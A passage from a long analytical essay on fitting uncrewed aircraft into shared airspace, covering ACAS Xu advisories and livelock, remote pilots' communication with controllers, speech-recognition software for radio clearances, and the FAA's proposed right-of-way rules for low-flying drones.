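In the results summarised by Stroeve and colleagues, pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to the longer-range guidance, including the call to the controller, and about 2.8 seconds to respond to a resolution advisory. Individual responses to advisories ranged from under one second to more than ten. Under the standard, pilots should respond within 5 seconds to a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to an update.

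The 2.8-second average was short largely because the ground station automatically entered the advised heading or altitude into the autopilot controls, so the pilot only had to check it and click "Send". A pilot who had to type in the heading would take longer.

Pilots followed 94 percent of vertical advisories, whether new or updated. They also followed 94 percent of first horizontal advisories, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. The system could change the advised heading every five seconds, and pilots told Smith and colleagues that an update seemed redundant when the aircraft was already turning. Skipping an update does no harm while the aircraft still has far to turn. But if the new heading requires a longer turn, the aircraft will stop turning too soon unless the pilot sends a later update.

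The problem lies as much in the advice as in the pilots. When a system keeps correcting itself, people learn to treat any single correction as unimportant, and they may ignore the one that matters. Issuing fewer updates would address this, as would an autopilot that applies them without the pilot having to click.

### Two aircraft that could not get past each other

Sixteen pilots cannot fly enough encounters to test an avoidance system thoroughly, so researchers also simulate the pilot. An earlier model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory used experimental data to set how long a pilot takes to respond and whether the pilot turns or changes height, but it left out the return to the original route. Stroeve and colleagues included the return, which turned out to cause problems.

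The simulated pilot reads the bands, picks the nearest heading or climb rate outside them, and acts after a delay. For example, if the bands cover headings from 22.5 degrees left to 37.5 degrees right, the pilot turns 22.5 degrees left. The pilot returns to the planned course once it can do so while staying outside the bands. The researchers can vary 26 settings, such as the delay and the safety margin, or 40 if some of the behaviour is random.

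Researchers simulated 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft, both equipped with ACAS Xu and on a direct collision course. In one encounter, both flew at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending. With a 14.5-second response delay, which included a call to the controller, the aircraft wavered and then passed each other. With a 4.5-second delay, they never got past each other. Each turned away until its guidance bands, which mark headings to avoid, cleared. It then turned back, and the bands reappeared. Five minutes after they were due to meet, the aircraft were still swerving and had flown nearly nine extra nautical miles between them, though they had stayed well clear of each other throughout.

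Computer scientists call this livelock, meaning that two processes keep reacting to each other but neither finishes. People who meet in a corridor and repeatedly step to the same side have the same problem.

When the researchers added realistic sensor errors and ran this encounter ten times, the aircraft got past each other in seven runs. This is probably because the errors can make one aircraft see its bands clear slightly earlier than the other does. The two then stop mirroring each other, and one can get ahead.

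The results are more mixed across the full set of encounters. The next table covers pilots who followed only the longer-range guidance. An encounter "dragged on" if an aircraft still had guidance or an advisory two minutes after the expected collision.

| Guidance followed and delay | Lost well clear, perfect sensors | Lost well clear, sensor errors | Dragged on, perfect sensors | Dragged on, sensor errors |
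| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical and horizontal, short delay | 2.8% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 6.5% |
| Vertical and horizontal, long delay | 9.7% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Vertical only, short delay | 12.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal only, short delay | 16.7% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 11.7% |

Sensor errors reduced losses of well clear in every row, but they did not prevent prolonged encounters when delays were long. This shows that a simulation with perfect sensors can mislead, because it lets two aircraft stay synchronized when real ones seldom would.

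The percentages are not forecasts either, because the simulated pilots ignored right-of-way rules, which often require one aircraft to hold its course, and no controller stepped in. Real pilots would probably stop swerving sooner, but they make related mistakes. In NASA's experiment, some losses of well clear happened because a pilot turned back to the route too soon.

### Should the aircraft respond by itself?

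The ACAS Xu standard lets an autopilot carry out a resolution advisory, and the remote pilot can override it. Most pilots in NASA's experiment opposed making the response fully automatic for now. They wanted the final say in case the aircraft did something undesirable, though some would accept automatic execution if they could approve it first.

I find the case for automation stronger for vertical advisories, though caution is understandable. At 1,000 feet per minute, every six seconds of delay reduces separation by 100 feet, the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. An average response of 2.8 seconds is fast enough, but one of more than ten seconds may not be, and a remote pilot whose control link has failed cannot respond at all. Requiring the pilot's approval before an automatic manoeuvre would bring back the same delay. The pilot's judgement also adds little at this stage. BFU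 argued that even an airline pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides.

When the simulated pilots responded quickly to horizontal advisories alone, sensor errors contributed to near mid-air collisions that had not happened with perfect sensors. There were ten times as many runs with sensor errors, so rare failures had more chance to appear, but the results still show that a prompt response cannot make up for poor measurements.

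Aircraft should not automatically follow longer-range guidance in its present form. Stroeve and colleagues warn that an aircraft that strictly followed ACAS Xu's bands could end up in livelock, and they consider intelligent decisions by pilots and controllers essential. It is therefore better to automate the response to advisories and leave guidance to people. Pilots have time to use their judgement on uncoordinated guidance, but a coordinated advisory works only if both aircraft carry it out quickly.

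### Agreeing on routes earlier

Stroeve and colleagues suggest resolving livelock by giving an avoidance system its own aircraft's planned route, and preferably the other aircraft's, so that it can find a way back on course that does not start a new conflict.

*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) goes further by giving one aircraft priority, for instance because its engine has failed, and having the others move around it. These different roles remove the symmetry that causes livelock, although the approach is closer to giving orders than to negotiating.

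The software first plans a landing route for the aircraft in trouble, avoiding other traffic where it can. It then looks for remaining conflicts, adding extra distance to allow for position errors. Aircraft on the ground have to wait. For each one in the air, the software tries four changes: a new speed, a new altitude, an S-shaped detour, and a diversion to a holding point. It rejects any change that would increase the risk to other traffic and picks the least disruptive of those that work. If none works, the priority aircraft may need a different route.

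The researchers tested the software on more than 900 simulated forced landings among recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. It found a workable instruction in all 575 conflicts. The slowest case took 5.7 seconds on a personal computer, including one second for sending data both ways, and 93.5 percent of the instructions met the 35-second time threshold in the detect and avoid standard. The researchers have not yet measured how much the instructions would delay other flights.

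These results depend on the simulation's assumption that every aircraft shares its plans and follows instructions. The recorded aircraft had not agreed to do either. In real traffic, some aircraft would not share their plans, and a crew might refuse an instruction or follow a controller's instead, as the Tupolev's crew did. The 5.7 seconds also excludes the time a person would need to read and accept the change. If that took 17 seconds, as long as remote pilots needed to respond to guidance, the total would be about four times as long.

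## Working with air traffic controllers

When one aircraft turns away from another, it leaves the path the controller expected. Controllers plan the surrounding traffic assuming that each aircraft will follow its clearance, an instruction or permission to fly a particular route, heading or altitude. Controllers still give most clearances by voice on a shared radio frequency.

### One clearance, step by step

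*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) gives an example of a clearance and its readback from Prague. The controller said "csa six bravo charlie contact ruzyne ground one two one decimal nine", which consists of a call sign, a command to change to another controller, and the new frequency. The pilot repeated the frequency and the last part of the call sign. This was enough because the mistake the controller needed to catch was a wrong frequency.

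A readback shows that the pilot heard the words, but a pilot can repeat a message correctly and still misunderstand it. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport partly to a message about the order of departures, which a crew took as clearance to enter the runway.

The steps of this exchange stay the same when the pilot moves to the ground or software takes over, but each one becomes harder.

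| Step | Pilot on board | Remote pilot | Software alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hear the instruction | By radio | By radio to the aircraft, then over the control link | By radio, then speech recognition |
| Decide whether to accept it | Looks outside and at the instruments | Relies on displays | Checks it against stored data and sensors |
| Read it back | Speaks at once | Speaks, but the voice arrives late | Generates speech |
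| Carry it out | Sets the autopilot | Sends a command over the link | Changes the flight path itself |

### Delay and blocked calls

If two people transmit on the same frequency at once, listeners may hear only noise or part of a message. Neither speaker notices, because an ordinary aircraft radio cannot receive while it transmits. Pilots avoid overlapping transmissions by waiting for a gap.

A delay makes gaps hard to judge. Suppose a voice takes 0.4 seconds to travel between the aircraft and a remote pilot. The pilot hears the controller start to speak 0.4 seconds late, and the pilot's own voice also reaches the frequency 0.4 seconds late. Either one can therefore start without knowing about the other during a window of 0.8 seconds:

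blocking window = delay from aircraft to pilot + delay from pilot to aircraft

A delay of two seconds each way widens the window to four seconds. Before the Washington collision, a new transmission began about every four seconds, so a remote pilot on a frequency that busy would often talk over someone. This fits the experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, in which people talked over each other more often with the two-second delay.

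A telephone-style connection between the remote pilot's control station and the air traffic controller would avoid relaying speech through the aircraft. But other pilots would hear only the controller's half of the conversation unless the system also broadcast the remote pilot's voice.

### Text messages and overhearing

Controllers can also send some clearances as text by data link. The controller picks a standard message, such as an instruction to climb, and the pilot accepts or refuses it on a cockpit screen. Airliners already use this over oceans and for routine instructions in cruise.

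Text messages suit uncrewed aircraft well. They avoid problems with accents, noise and blocked calls, and software can load a new altitude from them without having to recognise speech. But a person has to notice, read and respond to each message, so controllers use voice for urgent instructions. An aircraft that could receive only text would therefore be hardest to reach when it urgently needed to turn.

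Text also keeps everyone else from hearing the conversation. A pilot who listens to the frequency may learn that the aircraft ahead has abandoned its landing, that someone has encountered ice, or that the controller has cleared another aircraft onto the same runway.

Software could recover some of this by listening too. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested software on recorded calls at an airport with no control tower, where pilots announce their intentions to one another. The software got many words wrong, but with background information about aviation and the airport, it identified who was speaking and what they intended with high accuracy. Software can use an overheard call that it understands only roughly, but it has to understand a clearance exactly.

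### An uncrewed aircraft among airliners at Rotterdam

Bleakley and Sunil's *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities* describes a series of European simulator trials. An active military drone pilot flew a simulated SkyGuardian, a turboprop with a 24-metre wingspan, in ordinary traffic around Rotterdam. Three retired controllers, each with at least 30 years' experience, handled the tower, approach and en-route positions. Other professional pilots flew the surrounding aircraft.

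Controllers normally resolve conflicts before an avoidance system has to issue an alert, so the researchers had to create conflicts deliberately. They told other pilots to make mistakes and switched off the en-route controller's conflict alert. They then ran the ten most demanding of 31 scenarios and, after each one, asked the controllers and the remote pilot to rate workload, situation awareness, safety and acceptability.

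In one scenario, the controller cleared the airliner KLM211 to descend, but the crew of KLM121, behind it, followed the instruction instead and descended towards the uncrewed aircraft. The remote pilot got his first alert only 18 seconds before the two aircraft were due to be closest. He turned left at once without asking the controller. A few seconds later, the crew of KLM121 received a TCAS instruction to climb, which resolved the conflict.

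The turn surprised the controller, who had expected a vertical manoeuvre. It took the aircraft three miles off course, where it could have met other traffic. He rated his workload and situation awareness as worse than on an uneventful flight, but safety and acceptability as no different. The remote pilot rated only safety and acceptability as worse. The turn was still a useful precaution, because it would have increased the closest distance between the two aircraft from 0.3 to 0.7 nautical miles if the airliner had ignored its advisory.

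The trials also tested a substitute for visual separation. A remote pilot cannot see the aircraft ahead, but can select it on the traffic display and accept responsibility for staying behind it. None of the three scenarios ended in a landing under this arrangement, because each included a deliberate disruption. In one, a helicopter turned in too early, above and behind the uncrewed aircraft. The remote pilot followed the prescribed procedure and abandoned the landing, which meant climbing towards the helicopter when a left turn would have been safer.

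The trials are better evidence about which procedures fail, such as responding the same way to every alert near an airport, than about whether suitably equipped uncrewed aircraft can join existing traffic safely. Bleakley and Sunil write that the trials "proved" they can, which is too strong a claim for ten staged scenarios with one remote pilot, who knew about most of the conflicts in advance. General Atomics, which makes the SkyGuardian, paid for the research.

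### What "contact the controller first" costs

In the pilot model used by Chen and colleagues, calling the controller for approval takes 11 of the 19 seconds between a corrective alert and the command. Two aircraft closing at 400 knots cover 1.2 nautical miles in those 11 seconds. In the KLM121 encounter, less than 19 seconds were available.

The call also takes up the controller's attention. In an earlier round of the Dutch trials, controllers often noticed a conflict just as the alert came, and had already begun to resolve it when the remote pilot called. Bleakley and Sunil recommend that the pilot wait briefly for an instruction before calling. Waiting makes sense when the alert comes early, but it uses some of the time meant for the call.

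Not calling the controller has drawbacks too, as NASA's experiment at Santa Rosa airport showed. Rorie, Fern and colleagues staged 216 conflicts during approaches to land. Pilots had the controller's approval for only 9 to 22 percent of manoeuvres, depending on the display and on whether they were leaving their route or returning to it. In earlier experiments in cruising flight, pilots had approval for 48 percent of manoeuvres to leave their route and 88 percent of manoeuvres to return to it.

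The tower controller was concerned about how many circles and other turns pilots made close to the runway. Even so, the controller judged separation adequate in 301 of 324 assessments and found only seven unnecessary manoeuvres. The most common complaint, with 47 cases, was about communication, mainly because pilots had not reported traffic or a turn.

These ratings were much more favourable than the formal count of losses of well clear, which used distances meant for cruising flight. They reflect one retired controller's judgement, but they suggest that tower controllers may tolerate a close pass more readily than an unannounced turn.

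### When the aircraft cannot take instructions

Controllers cannot steer an aircraft that has lost its control link, so they must direct other aircraft around it, and to do that they need to know where it will go. The special transponder code shows that the link has failed, but not which way the aircraft will turn or at what altitude it will fly.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If an aircraft loses the link to its remote operator, such instructions protect it for as long as it follows its last clearance. Once it turns onto its stored lost-link route, they protect it only if the controller allowed for that route as well.

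The Rotterdam trials included a link failure just after take-off. The aircraft changed its transponder code and flew to a pre-set waiting point at 3,000 feet. About 20 seconds after the failure, the remote pilot telephoned the approach controller, and they confirmed the plan. The controller put the call on speaker so that the remote pilot could hear the radio, but the other pilots could not hear the call.

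On the way to the waiting point, the aircraft came into conflict with a Boeing 737 whose crew had orders to ignore TCAS. The uncrewed aircraft followed its own advisory automatically, descended, and then returned to 3,000 feet. The controller could follow this because the simulator showed TCAS advisories on the radar screen, which real Dutch screens did not do at the time. The remote pilot knew nothing about it and would have liked the controller to tell him.

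The participants agreed that returning to the planned altitude was the better design. It might restart the conflict, but TCAS could act again and the controller could move the other aircraft. An aircraft that stayed where the advisory left it could block several altitudes or drop out of controlled airspace.

The earlier round produced some practical rules for lost-link plans and telephone calls:

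- The plan should specify the altitude at each stage as well as the route.
- Every phase of flight needs a waiting point away from the main streams of traffic.
- The remote pilot should make the telephone call, because the pilot is likely to notice the radio failure first.
- The call should normally go to the last control facility the pilot spoke to. During take-off it should go to the approach controller, and during a handover between sectors it should go to the next en-route centre.

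Even in the later trial, neither the pilot nor the controller was sure when to stop using the telephone once the link came back.

### How well software hears control radio

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Chung adapted a model that combines speech recognition with a language model. The adapted model's error rate was 1.2 percent on clear, simulated controller speech but 16.7 percent on real radio recordings with Czech accents. At the higher rate, the transcript of a 12-word clearance like the one from Prague would contain two errors on average.

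Training on one accent may not help with another. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) reports an error rate of 9.8 percent for a model tuned to Southeast Asian accents, but 51 percent for the same model on a standard set of simulated controller speech from other speakers. A busy international airport needs software that works for many accents.

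Call signs are especially difficult for software to recognize because they contain digits that sound alike over a noisy radio, and most are rare, so the software gets few examples of each. *ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports 922 different call signs in about 203 hours of recordings. Speakers also shorten call signs, as the Prague pilot did. ADS-B can help by supplying a list of nearby aircraft, so the software only has to choose among those. However, it would still have to distinguish KLM121 from KLM211 if both were on the list.

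Call signs become one of the easier parts to understand once speech has been transcribed. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 accurate transcripts of ground-control calls from Singapore's Changi Airport. The stronger models usually identified the call sign, but many did badly on runways and on conditions such as where to stop. The best model passed 42 percent of the time in a strict test that required the right action and every critical detail.

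The researchers then replaced the accurate transcripts with the output of general-purpose speech recognisers, and the pass rate fell from an already low 16 percent to zero. This was close to a worst case, because the language model was small and the researchers had not trained it for control radio. Today's best models would probably do much better, but even they might not be able to recover a digit that the recogniser missed.

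Speed also matters, because a controller who heard nothing for six seconds would probably repeat the instruction. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that listens for runway conflicts. On average, the assistant took about 5.9 seconds to recognise speech and 7.7 seconds to give its first warning. The recognisers in the Singapore test took about a second or less, so such a long delay is avoidable.

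### How a misheard clearance gets caught

If software interprets a controller's "flight level two four zero" as "two five zero", a spoken readback gives the controller a chance to correct the error. This works only if the software generates the readback from the altitude it is about to fly. If it repeated the controller's words instead, the readback would sound right while the aircraft flew to the wrong level.

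The controller may still miss the mistake, so researchers are developing software that compares the controller's instruction with the readback. Chung cites an earlier comparison in which people judged 95.6 percent of readbacks correctly and an automated system judged 59.9 percent correctly. Deng and colleagues report 91 percent for a newer system, but they tested it on text from partly artificial conversations instead of radio audio.

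Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested whether language models could tell safe readbacks from unsafe ones. Without special training or detailed instructions, the models were right 71 to 79 percent of the time. This was little better than always answering "wrong", which would have scored 70 percent because 700 of the 1,000 test readbacks were wrong. After training, three small models reached 93 to 95 percent. They still had trouble with readbacks that left out a condition, such as "climb to flight level 350" without "after passing RIVER".

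Even 95 percent accuracy would cause too many false alarms. Suppose one readback in 100 is wrong and the monitor judges 95 percent of both right and wrong readbacks correctly. In 1,000 readbacks, it would catch nine or ten of the ten errors but also flag about 50 correct readbacks. Five out of six alarms would be false, and busy controllers would soon learn to ignore them.

In the same study, 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious different errors would be. They considered a wrong altitude, runway or call sign more serious than a wrong speed or frequency. A monitor could use these ratings to interrupt the controller only for the more serious errors and show the others silently on the screen.

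### Advice for the controller

Software already helps controllers by predicting flight paths and warning of conflicts. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in use makes the controller's decisions, despite more than 50 years of research. They argue that researchers have often simplified the job so much that their solutions do not fit real control rooms.

Controllers reject advice when it addresses a problem they do not think exists. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two experimental programs direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. One program treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". With that difference, the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes, so the controller has plenty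 of time to act later. The display showed which aircraft the program treated as relevant, so the controllers could see why it was being too cautious.

Another approach shows the controller every safe option instead of a single recommendation. The display shades the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the controller can choose anything outside the shaded area. This resembles the bands on a remote pilot's display. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the control centre at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic, introduced such a tool in 2024.

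Controllers find these displays easy to interpret, but do not necessarily choose more efficient routes with them. An optimising program may find a shorter route, but controllers are less likely to accept it if they cannot see why it is better. Zou and colleagues tried to combine the displays with optimisation by writing a program that searches the safe area for routes with several turns. In a Dutch sector, its fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average, quick enough to update while a controller tries out different routes. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand or accept its suggestions.

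Explanations can also come after a decision. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program that records each conflict it detects and the solution it chooses, so that controllers can replay its decisions. Replays are useful for training and for finding recurring mistakes in the software, but not when a controller has only seconds to decide.

NATS and its research partners now assess such programs using exercises from the course for trainee controllers. Each program directs traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor grades its safety, control, planning and coordination. The programs send instructions directly to the simulated aircraft instead of using radio communication, so a good grade would not show that a program could handle a misheard clearance or a pilot who refuses an instruction.

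### The same treatment or separate procedures?

One argument for treating uncrewed aircraft like any others is controller workload, since a controller who has to remember a second set of rules for some aircraft can apply the wrong set. In the Rotterdam trials, controllers adapted quickly, and workload ratings were low for the baseline flight through ordinary en-route traffic. Separate airspace would also leave less room for other aircraft. Kopardekar favours integration where possible and segregation only where necessary, because segregation reduces flexibility for many operators.

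The case for separate procedures is that the aircraft perform differently. The simulated SkyGuardian's target rate for a first TCAS climb or descent was 500 feet per minute, a third of an airliner's. A slow aircraft in a stream of fast ones forces the controller to keep adjusting the others. Kopardekar compares the problem to a road in India where a bus, a rickshaw and a cow share a lane and all move at the cow's speed. Keeping different aircraft on different routes makes the traffic more predictable.

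I think the evidence favours using the same clearances and separation distances for all aircraft, with a few additions for uncrewed ones. The controller's screen should identify these aircraft as uncrewed and show their lost-link plans. Controllers should let a remote pilot follow another aircraft to the runway only if the two aircraft fly at similar speeds. Separate routes make sense where a large difference in speed would disrupt the flow of traffic.

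This judgement could change as the number of uncrewed aircraft grows. The Rotterdam scenarios had only one at a time, and trials with several were still to come. If a satellite failure cut the links to five at once, the controller would have five aircraft that could not take instructions and perhaps five remote pilots trying to telephone. The waiting points would then have to keep the aircraft apart from one another as well as be safe for each one.

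## Who gives way at low altitude, and how aircraft make themselves visible

Controllers have little to do with most flights below 400 feet, where small drones operate. Helicopters, crop dusters, gliders and light aeroplanes also fly there, and their pilots avoid one another mainly by sight.

This works badly with drones. A drone 35 centimetres across, seen from 240 metres away, looks about as big as the smallest letter a person with normal eyesight can read on an eye chart. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers that distance in under five seconds. A 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, cited by the private pilots' association AOPA (2025), modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The pilot's chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50 percent in every case, and well under 10 percent for drones like those hobbyists fly. A pilot close to the ground also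 has few safe directions to turn.

The drone therefore has to do most of the detecting, but many of these aircraft broadcast nothing. At least 17,000 aircraft in the United States have no electrical system to power ordinary ADS-B Out equipment. Some owners who could install it worry that the authorities would use the broadcasts to enforce noise rules. GAO notes that federal law bars the FAA from opening a non-criminal investigation based on ADS-B data alone, but the agency may use the data once it has another reason to investigate.

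### How a drone detects other aircraft

Drone operators have four main ways to detect aircraft.

| Equipment | How it works | Main strength | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADS-B In | Receives position broadcasts, on the drone or on the ground | Gives position and speed from a few miles away | Aircraft that do not broadcast, hills, jammed or faked satellite signals |
| Cameras | Software looks for aircraft in images taken from the drone or a tripod | Can cover every direction | Birds, clouds, darkness |
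| Microphones | Software compares sounds with a library of engine and propeller noise | Can identify the type of aircraft and its general direction | Wind, traffic noise |
| Ground radar | Detects radio signals reflected off the aircraft | Works day and night | Short range, difficult to move |

Pilots' groups told GAO that the safest arrangement today would be ADS-B In plus one of the other three. The second sensor would detect aircraft that do not broadcast, and it would still work if someone jammed the satellite signals. Drone companies replied that extra sensors make a drone heavier, and a heavier drone does more damage in a collision. Ground-based sensors avoid the extra weight, but then the drone can fly only in the area they cover.

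The FAA currently grants companies waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight, and each applicant has to explain how its drones will avoid other aircraft. GAO found that the agency had approved more than 1,000 waivers by December 2025. The FAA had approved at least one operator to use each type of equipment in the table, but most waivers relied on ADS-B In.

Transportation Department officials told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft. Relying on it may still be reasonable under a waiver, because the FAA examines each operation separately and can set conditions. It is harder to justify in a general rule for drones that may fly almost anywhere.

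### Why most drones may not broadcast their own position

The FAA fears that drones would saturate the ADS-B frequency because aircraft do not take turns transmitting. If two messages reach a receiver at the same time, it may lose both.

A simple model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. On the main ADS-B frequency, a message lasts 120 millionths of a second, and an aircraft sends about six per second. If transmissions start at random times, the share of messages that arrive without overlapping another is

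share = e^(−2 × n × 6 × 0.00012)

where *n* is the number of other transmitters within range. The 2 is there because a message can overlap one that starts just before it or just after it. With 100 transmitters, 87 percent of messages arrive intact, but with 1,000 only 24 percent do. Real receivers can often recover the stronger of two overlapping messages, while transponder replies on the same frequency make the crowding worse. The FAA expected the US commercial drone fleet alone to exceed a million by the end of 2025, so a busy city could plausibly have enough drones in the air to interfere with broadcasts from airliners.

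As a result, a drone can often detect a helicopter that cannot detect the drone electronically. Most drones broadcast an identification signal, called Remote ID, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but it is meant to help the police find the operator. One researcher told GAO that some Remote ID transmitters had enough range for a pilot to avoid the drone, while others that met the same FAA standard reached only a fraction as far.

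The FAA eventually wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. This would need new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, but GAO found that the FAA had not set out specific steps for developing it. The FAA's detect-and-avoid roadmap ran to 2030 but listed only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into waivers and the new drone rule instead. GAO recommended that the FAA define who will do what, at what cost and by when, and the Transportation Department agreed.

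Meanwhile, more crewed aircraft could carry a cheap portable transmitter. The FAA has a standard for a simple beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one when GAO asked, partly because of development costs. The FAA tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024 and found that the signal weakened depending on the device's position in the cockpit, its orientation, and the aircraft's construction. These losses multiply, so if each of the three halved the signal's power, an eighth would remain and the range in open air would fall to about a third.

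### The proposed right-of-way rule

Under current rules, a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. In August 2025, the FAA proposed changing this in Part 108, a set of regulations that would also replace most waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight. Part 108 would cover flights mostly below 400 feet, including flights by crop-spraying drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds.

The idea came from a committee that the FAA set up in 2021. In 2022 it recommended that crewed aircraft without a transmitter give way to drones, although its members from crewed aviation objected. The FAA told GAO that the recommendation did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, but the FAA's proposal still follows the same principle.

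FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the rule. A drone flying under Part 108 would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these exceptions applied:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or another approved device.
- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports.
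- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter is over a "Category 5" area, the most densely populated of the FAA's proposed categories.

In Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas, the drone would also have to be able to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting.

The proposal also creates "shielded areas", which include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. According to *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), a summary by the crop dusters' association NAAA, drones there would have priority over all aircraft, even those that broadcast their position. AOPA points out that the FAA states this priority in its explanation of the proposal but not in the text of the rule.

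### Three encounters

Suppose that a delivery drone is flying at 300 feet in uncontrolled airspace and meets each of three aircraft.

| Other aircraft | Who gives way now | Who would give way under the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glider without a transmitter, over farmland | Drone | Glider |
| Helicopter with ADS-B Out, over farmland | Drone | Drone, except in a shielded area |
| Light aircraft landing at a small airport | Drone | Drone |

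The glider is the hardest case because it has no engine to climb away with and its pilot probably cannot see the drone. The drone may not be able to detect the glider either, because the proposal would not require it to do so there. If neither the pilot nor the drone detects the other, giving the drone priority cannot prevent a collision and mainly determines who was at fault.

A glider at 300 feet is also usually about to land, sometimes in a field. AOPA asked whether the exception for landing aircraft covers places other than airports and heliports. If it does, the drone would have to give way to a glider it might not detect.

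The drone receives the helicopter's broadcast and moves away. But if the helicopter's transmitter fails in flight, the drone gains the right of way and the helicopter pilot may not know. The FAA later asked the public whether portable devices should warn the pilot when they stop working.

Who gives way also depends on whether the drone is following a power line. T&D World's *Safeguarding Human Flight Amid Drone Expansion* (2026) notes that utility helicopters work in power line corridors every day. They would have to avoid small drones that do not broadcast on ADS-B. According to NAAA's *Grassroots Alert*, the FAA had argued that there was only a "remote possibility" of a crop duster flying in a shielded area. Even if that is true, the argument does not cover helicopters that inspect or repair power lines.

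The landing aircraft keeps its priority whether or not it broadcasts its position. But at a small airport outside Class B and C airspace, a drone would not usually need equipment to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. Safety there would depend largely on keeping drones away from arriving traffic, and the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says drones would not be allowed to interfere with airport traffic patterns. AOPA wanted the FAA to define where an arrival begins and a departure ends, since a pilot could otherwise lose priority at an unknown point.

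### Pilots against drone operators

AOPA mainly objects that right of way has traditionally depended on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre. A balloon has priority over an aeroplane because it can hardly steer. Many drones can stop and hover or change direction abruptly, and they have nobody on board. AOPA would give drones priority only in a few cases, such as when a highly visible drone is hovering beside a structure to inspect it.

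Drone operators reply that a drone can avoid only what it can detect. AOPA agrees, but concludes that drones should carry equipment that detects every aircraft. Many drone companies consider this too expensive or too heavy, and some commenters on the proposal doubted that the technology had proved its value. Some called mandatory transmitters on all low-flying crewed aircraft the only workable solution. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost to pilots.

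The two sides also disagree about who should pay. AOPA argues that drone companies should bear the cost because they are newcomers, just as aircraft owners have had to buy equipment to use the airspace. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, argues in its analysis *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that the present system also burdens drone companies, because case-by-case waivers have limited how far they can expand.

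Portable transmitters have drawn more agreement. AOPA supports them and wants the government to subsidise them, as it once subsidised ADS-B Out. AOPA also wants every drone to carry its own receiver, because the proposed devices would transmit directly to nearby aircraft and not through the FAA's ground stations. An operator who relied on data from those stations would miss their signals. NBAA, which represents business aviation, recommended electronic conspicuity for everyone in the airspace, although its members worried about giving drones priority.

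Transmitters are probably the best first step, since one cheap device can make an aircraft visible to every suitably equipped drone and crewed aircraft nearby. But they are not enough on their own, because some pilots will not carry one and some devices will fail.

The weakest part of the proposal is its choice of where drones must detect silent aircraft. The FAA chose Class B and C airspace because low-flying traffic is most concentrated there, but the amount of traffic alone is a poor guide to where drones need this equipment, because nearly all of that traffic already has to broadcast. As a hypothetical example, suppose that such an area has ten times as many low-flying aircraft as a stretch of farmland, but only 1 percent of them are silent, compared with 30 percent over the farmland. A drone would then meet silent aircraft three times as often over the farmland. The FAA asked for data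 on how often aircraft near busy airports fly without broadcasting.

Pilots also cannot tell by looking down exactly where a Category 5 area begins, so the right of way could change without their noticing. AOPA wants drones to detect and give way to all crewed aircraft everywhere. That would be simpler for pilots, but every drone operator would have to pay for detection equipment, even where aircraft that don't broadcast their position almost never fly. A compromise would be to require the equipment only around gliding sites, farmland where crop dusters work and power lines that helicopters service.

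### Europe's requirement to be visible

The European Union instead requires some crewed aircraft to continuously make their position available to the companies managing drones. The requirement, in Regulation 2021/666, has applied since January 2023. It covers crewed aircraft that enter U-space, the zones countries can designate for drone traffic, without receiving an air traffic control service. Pilots can comply by using ADS-B Out, a low-power transmitter or a mobile phone application.

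A glider pilot without any of these would have to stay out of the zone. Under the American proposal, the same pilot could fly almost anywhere at low altitude but would often have to give way to drones. The European rule is easier to follow and gives drone operators better information, but it limits the pilot's use of the airspace. It also does nothing to make silent aircraft visible outside the zones.

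### What the collision records can and cannot tell us

Official records contain few collisions. The NTSB told GAO in October 2024 that it had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States since 2006. It later said that five were mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft.

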